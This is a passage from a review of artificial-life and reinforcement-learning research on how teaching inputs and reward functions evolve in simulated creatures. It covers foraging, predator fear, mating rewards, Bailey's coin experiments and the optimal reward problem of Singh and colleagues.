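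They also replaced the inherited teacher with a second network that predicts the next sensor readings, and used the prediction errors to adjust the weights. In eight of 11 runs, the best robot never crashed in 1,000 trials, and those eight went on for 50,000 trials without a crash. This is evidence for using targets that come from the world, but the predicting robots also had hidden units and 101 weights, which changed slowly, so some of their stability may come from learning less.

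### Why a good teaching input can differ from the desired response

In *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses*, Nolfi and Parisi (1994) used evolution to search for the teaching inputs that work best in what they call ecological networks, whose outputs affect what they sense next. They found that a teaching input different from X worked better than X itself for obtaining a desired output X.

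In ordinary supervised learning, it would make little sense to train a network on anything but the right answer. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits, for example, sees the same images whatever it answers. But what a creature sees depends on which way it turns. Nolfi and Parisi therefore distinguish two effects of a teaching input. It brings the network's output closer to the teaching input, and it changes the creature's behaviour and therefore the experiences it learns from. They interpret the evolved teaching inputs as a compromise between these two effects.

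An invented example shows how this can happen. A creature walks past bushes, some of which hide berries. Searching takes time, so the creature does best by stopping at one bush in five and searching properly each time it stops. At birth, its stopping rate is 0.2, which is already right, and its searching output is also 0.2 but should be 1. Each lesson moves an output a fifth of the way towards its teaching input. At every bush the creature gets a lesson in stopping, but it gets a lesson in searching only when it stops.

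The teaching input for searching is always 1. The table shows the expected outputs after 20 bushes as the teaching input for stopping varies. The last column is the sum of the squares of the two remaining errors.

| Teaching input for stopping | Stopping (ideal 0.20) | Searching (ideal 1.00) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 throughout | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.074 |
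| 1.0 throughout | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.626 |
| 1.0 for ten bushes, then 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.010 |

When the teaching input is the ideal response, the creature keeps its perfect stopping rate but rarely practises searching. A teaching input of 0.4 makes it stop too often, but the extra practice at searching more than makes up for this. A teaching input of 1.0 gives it plenty of practice but leaves it stopping at almost every bush.

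The best result in the table comes from a teacher that changes. It first sends the creature to every bush, then corrects that habit. Nolfi and Parisi found the same order when they let the evolved teaching inputs change during learning. The inputs gave more weight early on to their effect on experience, and later to reducing the difference between the output and the teaching input.

Godzik and colleagues suspect that the effect arises when the taught outputs are closely tied to the creature's movements. The taught outputs in their robots are predictions of sensor readings, and these were mostly accurate in preliminary checks.

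The finding makes it harder to infer a creature's goals from its genes. An observer who saw a teaching input of 1.0 for stopping might conclude that evolution had favoured constant stopping, or that the gene had decayed. In Ackley and Littman's account of shielding, a mismatch between an inherited goal and useful behaviour is a fault that selection failed to remove, but here selection produces the mismatch because the mismatch improves the creature's eventual behaviour.

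### Foraging through the seasons

Both arenas in the robot experiment stayed the same throughout a robot's life. Robinson and Bullinaria asked in 2009 whether auto-teaching also helps when conditions change during life, possibly many times. Their creatures live on a 20-by-20 grid where a year lasts 600 days. Food is plentiful for the first 300 days and absent for the rest. A creature can eat a food item or bury it for later. Each item provides 35 units of energy, and a creature uses one unit per day and can store at most 100, so it must bury food in summer to survive the winter. Fitness is the number of days it survives, up to 5,000.

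In the first experiment, the creatures sensed the position of the nearest food, the time of year and their own energy. Auto-teaching made no significant difference over 20 evolutionary runs. Creatures with fixed networks evolved to bury food in summer, unless winter was near or their energy was low, and to eat their stores in winter. Because they were born with this policy, learning it would not have helped them.

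Robinson and Bullinaria then removed the inputs for season and energy. A creature standing on food now always received the same input, so a fixed network always responded the same way. Creatures with fixed networks evolved to eat whatever they found and died after about 410 days. This is close to the limit for a creature without buried food, since a full store at the end of summer lasts until day 400. Auto-teaching creatures survived for about 450 days. They buried food from birth and later switched to eating, but could switch only once.

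A third version let evolution set a separate learning rate for each weight. The network has two inputs, a bias and three outputs, so this raises the number of inherited values from 19 to 27, compared with nine for a fixed network. These creatures could switch between burying and eating many times and regularly reached the 5,000-day limit. The mechanisms differed between runs, and Robinson and Bullinaria did not determine exactly how they work.

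The teacher in these experiments gives the creature a crude sense of time rather than knowledge of what is good. That sense comes from the changing weights, since the creature's inputs no longer supply it. Robinson and Bullinaria acknowledge that a fixed network with a built-in timer would quite likely do as well. Their results suggest that auto-teaching helps when the right response varies in a way that current inputs don't reveal, and that its advantage can disappear once the creature has better senses or a memory.

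In Le's 2019 simulation, agents competed for food in a shared world, and those that combined evolution with self-teaching did better than those with only one of the two. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* notes that in the earlier grid experiments, each creature had its own copy of the world.

### Teaching inputs and evaluations

A teaching input specifies which response to make, so a creature can adjust all its outputs at once without trying other responses. Ackley and Littman's agents have only a number rating their situation, so they may need many attempts to find a good move.

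The extra work makes an evaluation more adaptable. An evaluation only has to identify a good result, whereas an inherited teacher has to contain the solution in some form. If a mutation swaps the connections to a creature's legs, the output for "left" turns it right. A creature that inherits a liking for being near food can learn the new arrangement, because its evaluation falls when it turns away from food. An auto-teaching creature continues to train the old outputs and walks away from food more and more reliably. Its teaching inputs depend on what it senses, but nothing checks whether following them improved its situation.

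An evaluation of what is good can still be wrong, and it also affects which experiences a creature has. The argument for teaching inputs that differ from the desired response should therefore apply to evaluations too. A strong liking for unfamiliar places might help a young creature learn where food grows, even if being in one has no value in itself.

Something like an evaluation can also evolve without a built-in component for it, as it did in some of the networks that saw rewards only as bright squares. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) started with an ancestor that could only reproduce and evolved small computer programs that had to follow trails of nutrients. The nutrients carried cues about which way to turn, and the programs had no access to their own score. When the meaning of the cues varied between generations but held steady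 for periods within a lifetime, some populations evolved to learn it. This was rare, because flexible strategies without learning often worked nearly as well. The programs that learned also evolved what Pontes and colleagues call an intrinsic value system, an innate gauge of experience that reinforced some actions and discouraged others.

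## Simulations that test which rewards keep a population alive

An inherited evaluation can work well without being accurate. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) evolved agents with a "motivation system", their term for the mechanism by which an animal evaluates how its actions affect its fitness. They tested several agent designs in worlds of differing complexity. In some cases, the evolved systems were accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' behaviour. The systems also tended to misrepresent the world systematically, and these distortions often made the behaviour more adaptive. This fits Nolfi and Parisi's finding that good teaching inputs can differ from the desired responses.

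One way to test a reward is to give it to a population that has to feed itself, reproduce and cope with change, and see whether the population lasts. This is more direct than checking the reward for accuracy, which won't show whether the reward is good if useful rewards can be inaccurate.

### When the value of food evolves

In 1994, Henrik Lund and Domenico Parisi let the nutritional value of food evolve. Their simulated organisms live among three types of food, and each inherits a "fitness formula" that sets how much energy it gets from an item of each type. In *Adaptive Approaches Towards Better GA Performance in Dynamic Fitness Landscapes*, Lund compares the formula to the bodily processes that extract energy from food. The formula isn't a reward, because the organisms don't learn from it. A mutation that raises the value of a food makes that food more nourishing for the organism, so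 the formula can't be mistaken in the way that a liking for sweet, poisonous berries can.

In one simulation, no food could be worth more than 4 units. The value of food type A reached this limit by about generation 200, and the organisms ate almost nothing else. The value of type B rose much more slowly. When it reached the limit around generation 1750, the organisms suddenly started to eat B about as often as A. The same happened with type C around generation 2250.

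The slow rise in B's value makes sense if organisms ate B only by accident. Suppose an organism eats 300 items of A and five of B. A mutation that adds one unit to the value of A gives it 300 more units of energy, while the same change to B gives it five. The sudden change in diet is harder to explain. Stopping for B may take time away from finding A, so that eating B increases an organism's total energy only once B is worth nearly as much as A.

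In another simulation, the values had no limit, but some of the organisms' preferred food disappeared every 200 generations, until none was left by generation 1000. The organisms quickly switched to a type they had previously neglected, and its value rose as they switched. What an organism seeks and what nourishes it can therefore change together when both are heritable. A reward doesn't change what nourishes an agent, so poison isn't nutritious even if the agent learns to like it.

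### Rewarding energy but not mating

Rewarding energy seems sensible, since an agent that runs out of it dies. Griffioen and colleagues tested this reward in agents that had to choose to mate, unlike Ackley and Littman's.

The world is a grid of 200 by 200 cells that starts with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant takes away twice the energy that an edible one provides, so an agent that eats at random loses energy on average. An agent needs at least two thirds of its meals to be edible to break even, before counting the energy it uses to live. Agents can mate from the age of 1,000 days and die at 7,300 days if they haven't starved by then. Each parent gives a third of its energy to the child.

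A decision tree controls each agent. Where the tree leaves a choice open, the probability of option $i$ depends on a learned bias $l_i$ and an inherited bias $g_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{l_i\,(1+g_i)}{\sum_j l_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

Offspring inherit the tree and the $g_i$ but not the learned biases $l_i$. The learning rule raises or lowers the $l_i$ according to how much energy the agent gains or loses from each action.

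With this reward, the agents learned to avoid mating because it meant giving away a third of their energy, which is usually worse than anything else an agent can do, including eating the wrong plant. Agents reproduced about once every 3,000 days, while the average age in the population was 1,000 days. After about 15,000 days, the population had nearly died out. The few matings that still took place came from agents that had not yet learned to avoid mating and from the random choices the program occasionally makes to keep agents exploring.

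Selection should favour agents that go on mating, but the formula limited how much inherited preferences could affect behaviour. The program scales the inherited biases to lie between 0 and 1, so an inherited preference can at most double an option's weight. It also ignores options with a negative learned bias whenever another option has a positive one. If every learned bias is negative, it picks the least negative. An inherited preference for mating therefore had no effect on an agent that had learned a negative bias towards it.

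Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy reward for mating with a fixed reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000. The populations survived with all three. Zero was enough because every action other than eating and mating uses energy and so has a negative reward. Higher rewards generally led to more mating, and the population learned faster to eat the right plants. They compare this reward to sexual pleasure, which makes mating attractive even when it is bad for the individual.

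They also report that evolution without learning led to extinction, but this comparison is weak evidence about evolution because selection had no time to improve anything. Those populations lasted only about 1,000 days. The founders were at most a year old at the start, so none could mate before about day 635, and a child born then could not have mated until day 1,635.

The learning populations survived the same period without learning to eat correctly. Their share of edible meals in the first 1,000 days was about the same as that of the non-learning populations, but they often chose to do nothing, which saved energy. Learning kept them alive long enough to reproduce, even though their strategy was poor.

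In a second set of runs, eating a poisonous plant took away only as much energy as an edible one provided. Populations survived with or without learning, and those without it got better at choosing plants sooner and stored more energy. Learning again protected agents that ate badly, but in this milder world the protection mostly slowed selection. Later, the non-learning agents became worse at choosing plants. Griffioen and colleagues explain that by then the agents had so much stored energy, and the population was so close to its maximum size, that selection favoured agents that concentrated on reproduction.

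The experimenters chose the mating reward here, so the results don't show that such a reward would evolve. Griffioen and colleagues suggest putting its size into the genome to find out.

### Rewards that evolve from birth and death

Kenji Doya's group in Japan has let rewards evolve in robots and simulations. Its small wheeled robots, called Cyber Rodents, recharge themselves from battery packs. As Doya describes them, they receive a reward for catching a pack, wander at random at first and gradually learn to approach the nearest pack in a straight line. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had a shortage of robots, so each robot hosted a population of virtual agents that took turns. The agents learned basic survival behaviours during their lifetimes, while evolution shaped their reward functions (the formulas that compute their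 rewards), the settings of their learning algorithm and how they chose between behaviours.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, moved the idea into a simulation with between 100 and 200 agents alive at a time. The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled arena and eat by touching food with their front. The probability of dying rises with age and with hunger, and the probability of having a child rises with energy. An agent's reward at each step is

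$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of items it eats and $|a_t|$ is how hard it pushes. The two weights start close to zero, and a child inherits them from its single parent with small random changes.

Every newborn starts with a random neural network and must learn all its behaviour, so inherited habits can't explain the results, although they could in Ackley and Littman's comparison and its re-run. The simulation shows which rewards evolve, but it has no control population whose rewards aren't inherited, so it can't show how much longer the evolved rewards keep a population alive.

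Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight on food, corresponding to pleasure in eating, and a negative weight on action, corresponding to fatigue. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in all five runs and mostly above 4. The action weight was slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two.

A liking for exertion is surprising because pushing at full force more than triples an agent's energy use, and the agents had fairly little energy to spare. When Kanagawa and Doya made pushing use 50% more energy, five of ten populations died out within about a million steps. When they doubled the energy it used, all ten did. They suspect that the positive weight on exertion helps newborns, which have no reason to move until they have found some food. The same reward could hinder an adult that already knows how to forage, but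 these agents keep one reward function for life.

Selection on rewards was weak where food was easy to find, because agents survived there whatever their rewards were. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and the food weight stayed only slightly positive. Almost nothing evolved when the food was always concentrated in the centre. When the concentration of food moved from corner to corner, the food weight became large again and the action weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

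This may also explain the oddest result. In one version, the arena contained poisonous items that agents could tell apart from food, yet the weight on poison became positive in most runs. An agent lost 0.4 or 0.6 units of energy by eating poison (the paper gives both figures) and gained 1 by eating food. There were up to 120 food items and 40 poisonous ones, and an agent that ate everything in that ratio would still gain an average of at least 0.6 units per item, so a liking for poison did limited harm.

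The runs also do not show that selection favoured the liking, because if positive and negative weights were equally likely, at least four of five runs would come out positive about 19% of the time. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the reward for the main food is stable, while less important rewards can evolve in many directions. Weights on a food worth only 0.2 units varied in the same way, from mainly negative to positive. A dislike of poor food could be useful if it leads agents to look for better food.

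### Fear, company and restraint

A starving agent gets some warning before it dies, because its energy falls first. Prey get no such warning before being eaten, so they cannot learn from it and need some inherited reason to keep away from predators. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates up to 450 prey and 50 predators evolving together. Both species learn, and both inherit four reward weights, for eating, pushing, seeing prey and seeing predators. The reward for seeing prey or predators is the corresponding weight times 0.1 times the closeness of the nearest animal of that kind, measured from 0 to 1. With a weight of −20 on predators, a predator at closeness 0.5 reduces the prey's reward by 1 at every step.

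Such a negative weight counts as fear in this study, although it punishes prey for seeing a predator. The sensors cover only the 120 degrees in front of an animal, so prey can end the punishment by turning their backs, even if the predator is still close behind. Turning away is often a good first move in an escape, but not seeing a predator is a slightly different goal from being far away from one.

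The study used five runs with about 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. Fear was common, but in two runs most prey evolved a positive weight on predators and a strong liking for the sight of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had partly replaced individual escape. The predators in these runs evolved almost no liking for the sight of prey, perhaps because the prey were coming to them.

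A third run contained both strategies, as its prey split into two lineages around step 5 million. One was mostly attracted to predators and lived in larger groups. The other feared predators, lived in smaller groups and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The fearful lineage became the larger one between steps 8 and 9 million. Because the two coexisted for millions of steps, it is hard to call either reward the correct one. The evidence that grouping protects prey is also only a correlation. Kanagawa and Doya didn't move prey of one lineage into the other's groups or measure how often each lineage was eaten.

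Conditions affected the rewards in mostly understandable ways:

- Predators with larger mouths, which could catch prey from a wider range of angles, led to stronger fear and a stronger liking for company.
- When food was scarcer, more prey preferred to be alone, presumably because neighbours compete for food.
- In the world with the most food, there were more predators, but most prey had a positive weight on them.

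The last result calls for caution because extinctions were so frequent in the rich world that the analysis used only five of 13 runs. The evolved rewards come from the populations that survived, and those that died out may have evolved different rewards.

Predators with large mouths evolved a negative reward for eating in most runs. In another large-mouth run, which the main analysis left out, the predators had high reward weights for eating and for seeing prey. The prey population suddenly fell, and the predators starved. Kanagawa and Doya therefore suggest that a dislike of eating may keep predators from destroying their food supply.

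It is unclear how selection would produce such restraint. A predator that eats less leaves more prey for all the others, including greedy ones, which will have more offspring. Populations of greedy predators might die out more often, but only one of the six runs with large mouths ended in extinction. A simpler explanation is that predators with large mouths may catch enough prey by bumping into them. The reward for eating would then matter little and could drift, as the food weight did in the arenas where food was easy to find. Giving some predators in a stable population a positive weight and counting their offspring would help distinguish the two explanations.

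Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent. Prey in the main experiment needed 20 to 30 units to reproduce. The weight on seeing a pit became positive in all five surviving runs, so no fear of pits evolved. Food collected around the pits, probably because agents ate the food elsewhere that was easier to reach, so a pit was a sign of food. Many agents died near pits, but some survived three or four falls.

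Kanagawa and Doya conclude from this contrast that the movement, deadliness and growing numbers of predators are important for the evolution of fear. But the pits differed from predators in all these respects at once. The attraction to pits also makes sense given the food around them, and that food alone could explain the result. Keeping food away from the pits would be a simple way to check this.

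### Parents that revise the rewards they pass on

Selection takes generations to change an inherited reward, and a population may die out first. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let mothers adjust the rewards their offspring inherit. His simulated creatures eat plants, mate, and collect and exchange objects. Each creature has a coefficient for every type of reward, such as 0.3 for food or 1 for producing offspring. It also inherits an expectation of how much reward of each type it should have collected by a given age.

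When a creature becomes a mother, the program compares the reward of type $i$ that she has accumulated, $A_i$, with the expectation for her age, $E_i$. It then changes both the coefficient $\theta_i$ and the expectation by a small fixed amount before passing them on:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta_i\,\text{sign}(A_i - E_i), \qquad E_i \leftarrow E_i + \alpha_i\,\text{sign}(A_i - E_i)$$

Suppose a mother gets 0.3 for each coin she picks up and expects a total of 6 at her age. If she has collected 15 coins, her total is 4.5, and her child will value coins slightly less than she did. If she has collected 25, her child will value them slightly more.

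Bailey's main test used coins because they are useless to the creatures. The creatures started with a reward for collecting coins, which took time they could have spent eating and mating. Populations did fine with a constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but always collapsed at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10, at either of two speeds, and varied what could change in response. "Body genes" in the table set traits such as size and lifespan.

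| What could change | Populations surviving the slower increase | Populations surviving the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse, from about 6,200 to 10,000 seconds on average under the slower increase, but couldn't prevent it, because the creatures were getting better at pursuing a goal that was killing them. When rewards could change, the coefficient for coins in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, while the coefficients for food and offspring hardly changed. The creatures still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

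The method also responded to objects with direct effects. When coins provided energy and made reproduction more likely, their coefficient rose to the maximum of 1. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply grew slowly, nine of 12 populations survived and almost entirely stopped collecting them. When the poison was stronger and the supply grew faster, none of 12 survived. Because both conditions changed together, it isn't clear which caused the extinctions.

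The inherited change depends on the mother's own life, as in Lamarck's theory, whereas Darwinian mutations are random with respect to a parent's experience. But the rule contains no information about whether coins are good or bad, so a mother who collects more than expected passes on a higher coefficient even if collecting them nearly starved her. Selection determines the direction in which the coefficient evolves, because creatures that waste less time on coins have more offspring on average.

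Selection also works less directly than on Ackley and Littman's agents. A single neural network controls all of Bailey's creatures and learns from all their rewards together. The inputs he lists for it do not include a creature's own coefficients, so two creatures in the same situation should behave alike even if one gets more reward for coins. A low coefficient for coins therefore doesn't help the creature that carries it, but reflects that its mother reproduced after collecting few coins. As low coefficients become more common, the average reward for coins falls, and the shared network learns to ignore coins. Bailey likens this to a majority vote.

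The coefficients stayed fixed in every condition without the new rule, so the experiment doesn't show that revising rewards by experience works better than mutating them at random. In a fair comparison, each creature would need its own network, so that a useful mutation could benefit the creature carrying it.

When body genes could also change, the outcome depended on how fast the increase was. Under the faster increase, all 12 populations died out. Bailey suggests that harmful variation in the body genes weakened them before their rewards had adapted. Under the slower increase, a population of smaller, shorter-lived creatures evolved and grew very numerous. They collected nearly all the coins without the population collapsing. Their changed bodies were part of the reason they escaped the conflict between collecting coins and surviving.

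### Rewards computed from gene survival

A designer could avoid bad proxies by rewarding fitness itself, as *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, by Abrantes and colleagues, does. At every step, the learner's reward is a count of the living agents, including the learner, with each agent weighted by the share of genes it has in common with the learner. A living agent with two living children that each have half its genes would receive $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$. In two simple simulated worlds, this method produced agents that were better at surviving and spreading their genes than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

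The main advantage is speed, because a mistaken reward doesn't harm the population for generations. The reward also stays aligned with fitness when the world changes. For example, if a new shrub is poisonous, agents that eat it receive less reward as soon as they or their relatives start to die.

But the program has to count gene copies across the whole population, which no animal can do. The reward also arrives late. Bailey notes a similar problem with rewarding an animal only for each surviving offspring, since it would have to perform a long series of unrewarded actions, perhaps several times, before it received anything to learn from. A liking for food or a fear of predators provides feedback much sooner, though it can be wrong. An experiment that skips the evolution of these likings and fears can't show which ones evolve or when they go wrong.

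Even a perfect reward for gene survival wouldn't guarantee that a population lasts. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, a predator might spread its genes fastest by catching as much prey as it can, until the prey population collapses and all the predators starve. An agent that looked far enough ahead could take this into account, but its restraint would achieve little unless the other predators also held back.

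## The optimal reward problem and what the simulations anticipated

The simulations with evolving rewards had no definition of the best reward an agent could have, so it is hard to tell whether a liking for exertion, or for the sight of a predator, is an adaptation or a mistake. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the best reward function for a given learning agent as the one that leads it to the highest fitness on average, whatever the function rewards. The task of finding this function later became known as the optimal reward problem.

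### The problem in symbols

The definition takes the agent's way of learning as given and varies only its reward. In a longer article of 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a formula. With $M$ for the environment, it reads

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),\,M\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

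The symbols have these meanings:

- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, and $A(r_A)$ is the same agent learning from the reward function $r_A$.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of allowed reward functions.
- $M$ is an environment drawn at random from the probability distribution $P$.
- $h$ is a history, meaning everything the agent observes and does in one lifetime in $M$.
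- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- The two $\mathbb{E}$s are averages, one over environments and one over the chance events within a life.
- $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average, which is the optimal reward $r_A^*$.

In practice, a program picks a reward function, runs a new agent for one lifetime in a randomly chosen environment and records its fitness. It repeats this many times for the same reward function, averages the fitness scores and moves on to the next reward function. The agent tries only to collect reward and never learns from $F$ directly.

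The set of allowed rewards has to include a fitness-based reward, whose total over a life equals the agent's fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward could be 1 for each birth. By definition, then, the optimal reward can't do worse than the fitness-based one, but it takes experiments to find out whether another reward does better.

### Rewards for things that fitness does not count

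Both 2009 experiments use a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. All the estimates start close to zero, so a new agent has no information about which actions lead to reward.

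In the first experiment, food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one life to the next. A meal prevents hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps in a 75,000-step life when the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly add to it.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

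| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward loses an extra 0.04 at every step in which it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had some penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

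The bottom row rewards an agent more for being thirsty, which looks odd. The 1.0 probably made little difference, because an agent is in that state only if its thirst returns just as it eats. Like the weights on minor foods in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the value is poor evidence of a useful preference.

The second experiment has two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, food is available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half.

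The search covered 54,000 reward functions. In the version with empty boxes, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was worthwhile even when they were empty. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with the boxes. When food appeared, they immediately ate at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

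The best rewards also changed how the agents foraged. Agents with these rewards ran back and forth between the two boxes, which on average takes fewer than the ten steps a box needs to close. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

Part of a reward's effect can come from the way Q-learning starts. If hunger gives a slightly negative reward, the agent soon rates the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, so it explores. A reward of exactly 0 for hunger lacks this effect and did very poorly. Singh and colleagues therefore also let the fitness-based reward use any two numbers, one for being fed and one for being hungry. The rewards for drinking and opening boxes outperformed this stronger version too, so their advantage doesn't come just from a better choice of scale.

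Psychologists describe play and exploration as intrinsically motivated, because animals seem to do them for their own sake. Singh and colleagues argue that such motives differ from a liking for food only in degree, because eating, sex and childhood play all predict reproductive success, some more directly than others.

### Why limited agents need other goals

A reward for opening empty boxes can raise fitness only because the agent doesn't already know what boxes are for. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalise this point. An agent is bounded if something such as a poor memory or an inability to plan far ahead limits how well it can pursue its goals. They argue that a designer should often give a bounded agent a different goal from the designer's own, and that the right goal depends on the limitation. For an animal, evolution takes the place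 of the designer, and fitness that of the designer's goal.

Their clearest test varies how far an agent can plan. The agent lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The worm can be up to eight steps away, and the agent can see it but plans only $d$ steps ahead. If the agent gets a reward only for eating, it has no reason to prefer one direction when the worm is more than $d$ steps away.

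The alternative reward also encourages variety. If the agent last took an action in a given place $c$ steps ago, taking it there again adds a reward proportional to $1 - 1/c$. Repeating an action immediately adds nothing, while repeating one last taken 20 steps ago adds 95% of the maximum. This leads the agent to explore the corridors systematically until the worm comes within range. In some cases, the best reward of this type helped the agent at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

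The benefit disappeared at both extremes of planning depth. An agent that cannot plan at all moves at random whatever its reward, and one that plans eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent never gains from having a separate goal. This is almost true by their definition of such an agent, because its designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions, so the fittest behaviour is available without changing the reward. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about human preferences in 2006, which Singh and colleagues quote. If people fully understood how the world works, it would be best for them to want as many descendants as possible. Because they don't, they have more descendants if they value intermediate things such as food and sex.

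An agent can live a long time and still be bounded in this sense, because its fitness depends on its whole life, including the time it spends acting poorly while it learns. This is true even of a Q-learning agent that can observe everything relevant and would, with enough time in an unchanging world, eventually find the fittest behaviour from a fitness-based reward.

Other experiments by Sorg and colleagues give the agent unlimited planning but a faulty picture of the world. The table shows how many worms the agents ate per 1,000 steps:

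| World | Random moves | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Near-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible worm | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first world, the agent cannot see the worm until reaching it. The agent also assumes that its current observation is enough to predict what comes next, so it keeps expecting food where it once found some. When rewarded only for eating, it gets stuck and eats far less than an agent that moves at random. With the best reward, which gives the variety term a coefficient almost seven times that of eating, the agent finds plenty of worms even though its predictions remain wrong.

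In the dark room, the agent cannot tell two adjacent squares apart. It keeps entering and leaving on the same side because it expects to come out on the other side sometimes. In the third world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent tries to push through. In both worlds, the best reward penalises visits to places the agent predicts badly, so it takes the long way round. The reward from the dark room also worked in the wind, where it led to 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps. This suggests that a goal suited to an agent's weakness can carry over to other worlds where the same weakness matters, but the evidence comes from only two small grids.

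The best reward can also depend on how long the agent lives. In an experiment in Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry them across the grid as bait for fish, worth 1 each. Fishing is much harder to learn. The best reward led agents to eat the worms when they lived for up to 25,000 steps, and to fish, which took about 12,000 steps to learn, when they lived for 26,000 or more. The food, the grid and the value of each meal were the same throughout.

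The best goal therefore depends on the learner and its lifespan as well as on the environment. Even if we knew exactly what food was worth to a species, we couldn't deduce from that alone how much the animals should like it. This makes it less puzzling that Batali and Grundy evolved inaccurate motivation systems, and it makes Nolfi and Parisi's evolved teaching inputs less puzzling too.

### Comparison with the 1991 simulation

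Ackley and Littman's simulation already chose goals by their effects on learning agents, but it differs from the 2009 experiments in several ways:

| | Ackley and Littman, 1991 | Singh and colleagues, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Implicit in who survives and reproduces | A score that counts meals or time without hunger |
| Search for goals | Selection, mutation and crossover | A test of every reward function on a list |
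| Starting behaviour | Inherited and evolving | Nearly blank |
| Surroundings | A shared world with other evolving agents | One agent alone in a randomly drawn world |
| Learning signal | The change in the evaluation | The reward for the current state |

The newer results are easier to interpret because the agents, unlike those of 1991, inherit no habits. Any difference in results between two reward functions therefore comes from the rewards and how the agent learns from them. Singh and colleagues also chose the best learning rate and amount of exploration for each reward function separately, so none did worse merely because the settings suited another better.

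Because the fitness score is explicit, it is also certain that the agent is rewarded for drinking even though the score does not count drinking. Nobody could establish this so directly for a preference in Ackley and Littman's world.

The exhaustive search identifies the best reward but does not show whether evolution would find it. The useful range of penalties for thirst was narrow, and mutations would keep pushing some offspring out of it. The search also tests every reward on a newborn agent that must learn all its behaviour, so good inborn behaviour cannot compensate for a bad reward. Such compensation, which Ackley and Littman called shielding and used to explain the extinction of their long-lived population, therefore cannot arise in the search.

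The theory has limited application to populations because its formula averages over a fixed distribution of environments. In the 1991 world, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so the best goal for one depends on the goals of the rest, and all of these goals change over time. The formula also measures one agent's fitness rather than the persistence of its population, and the two can conflict, as when predators overhunt.

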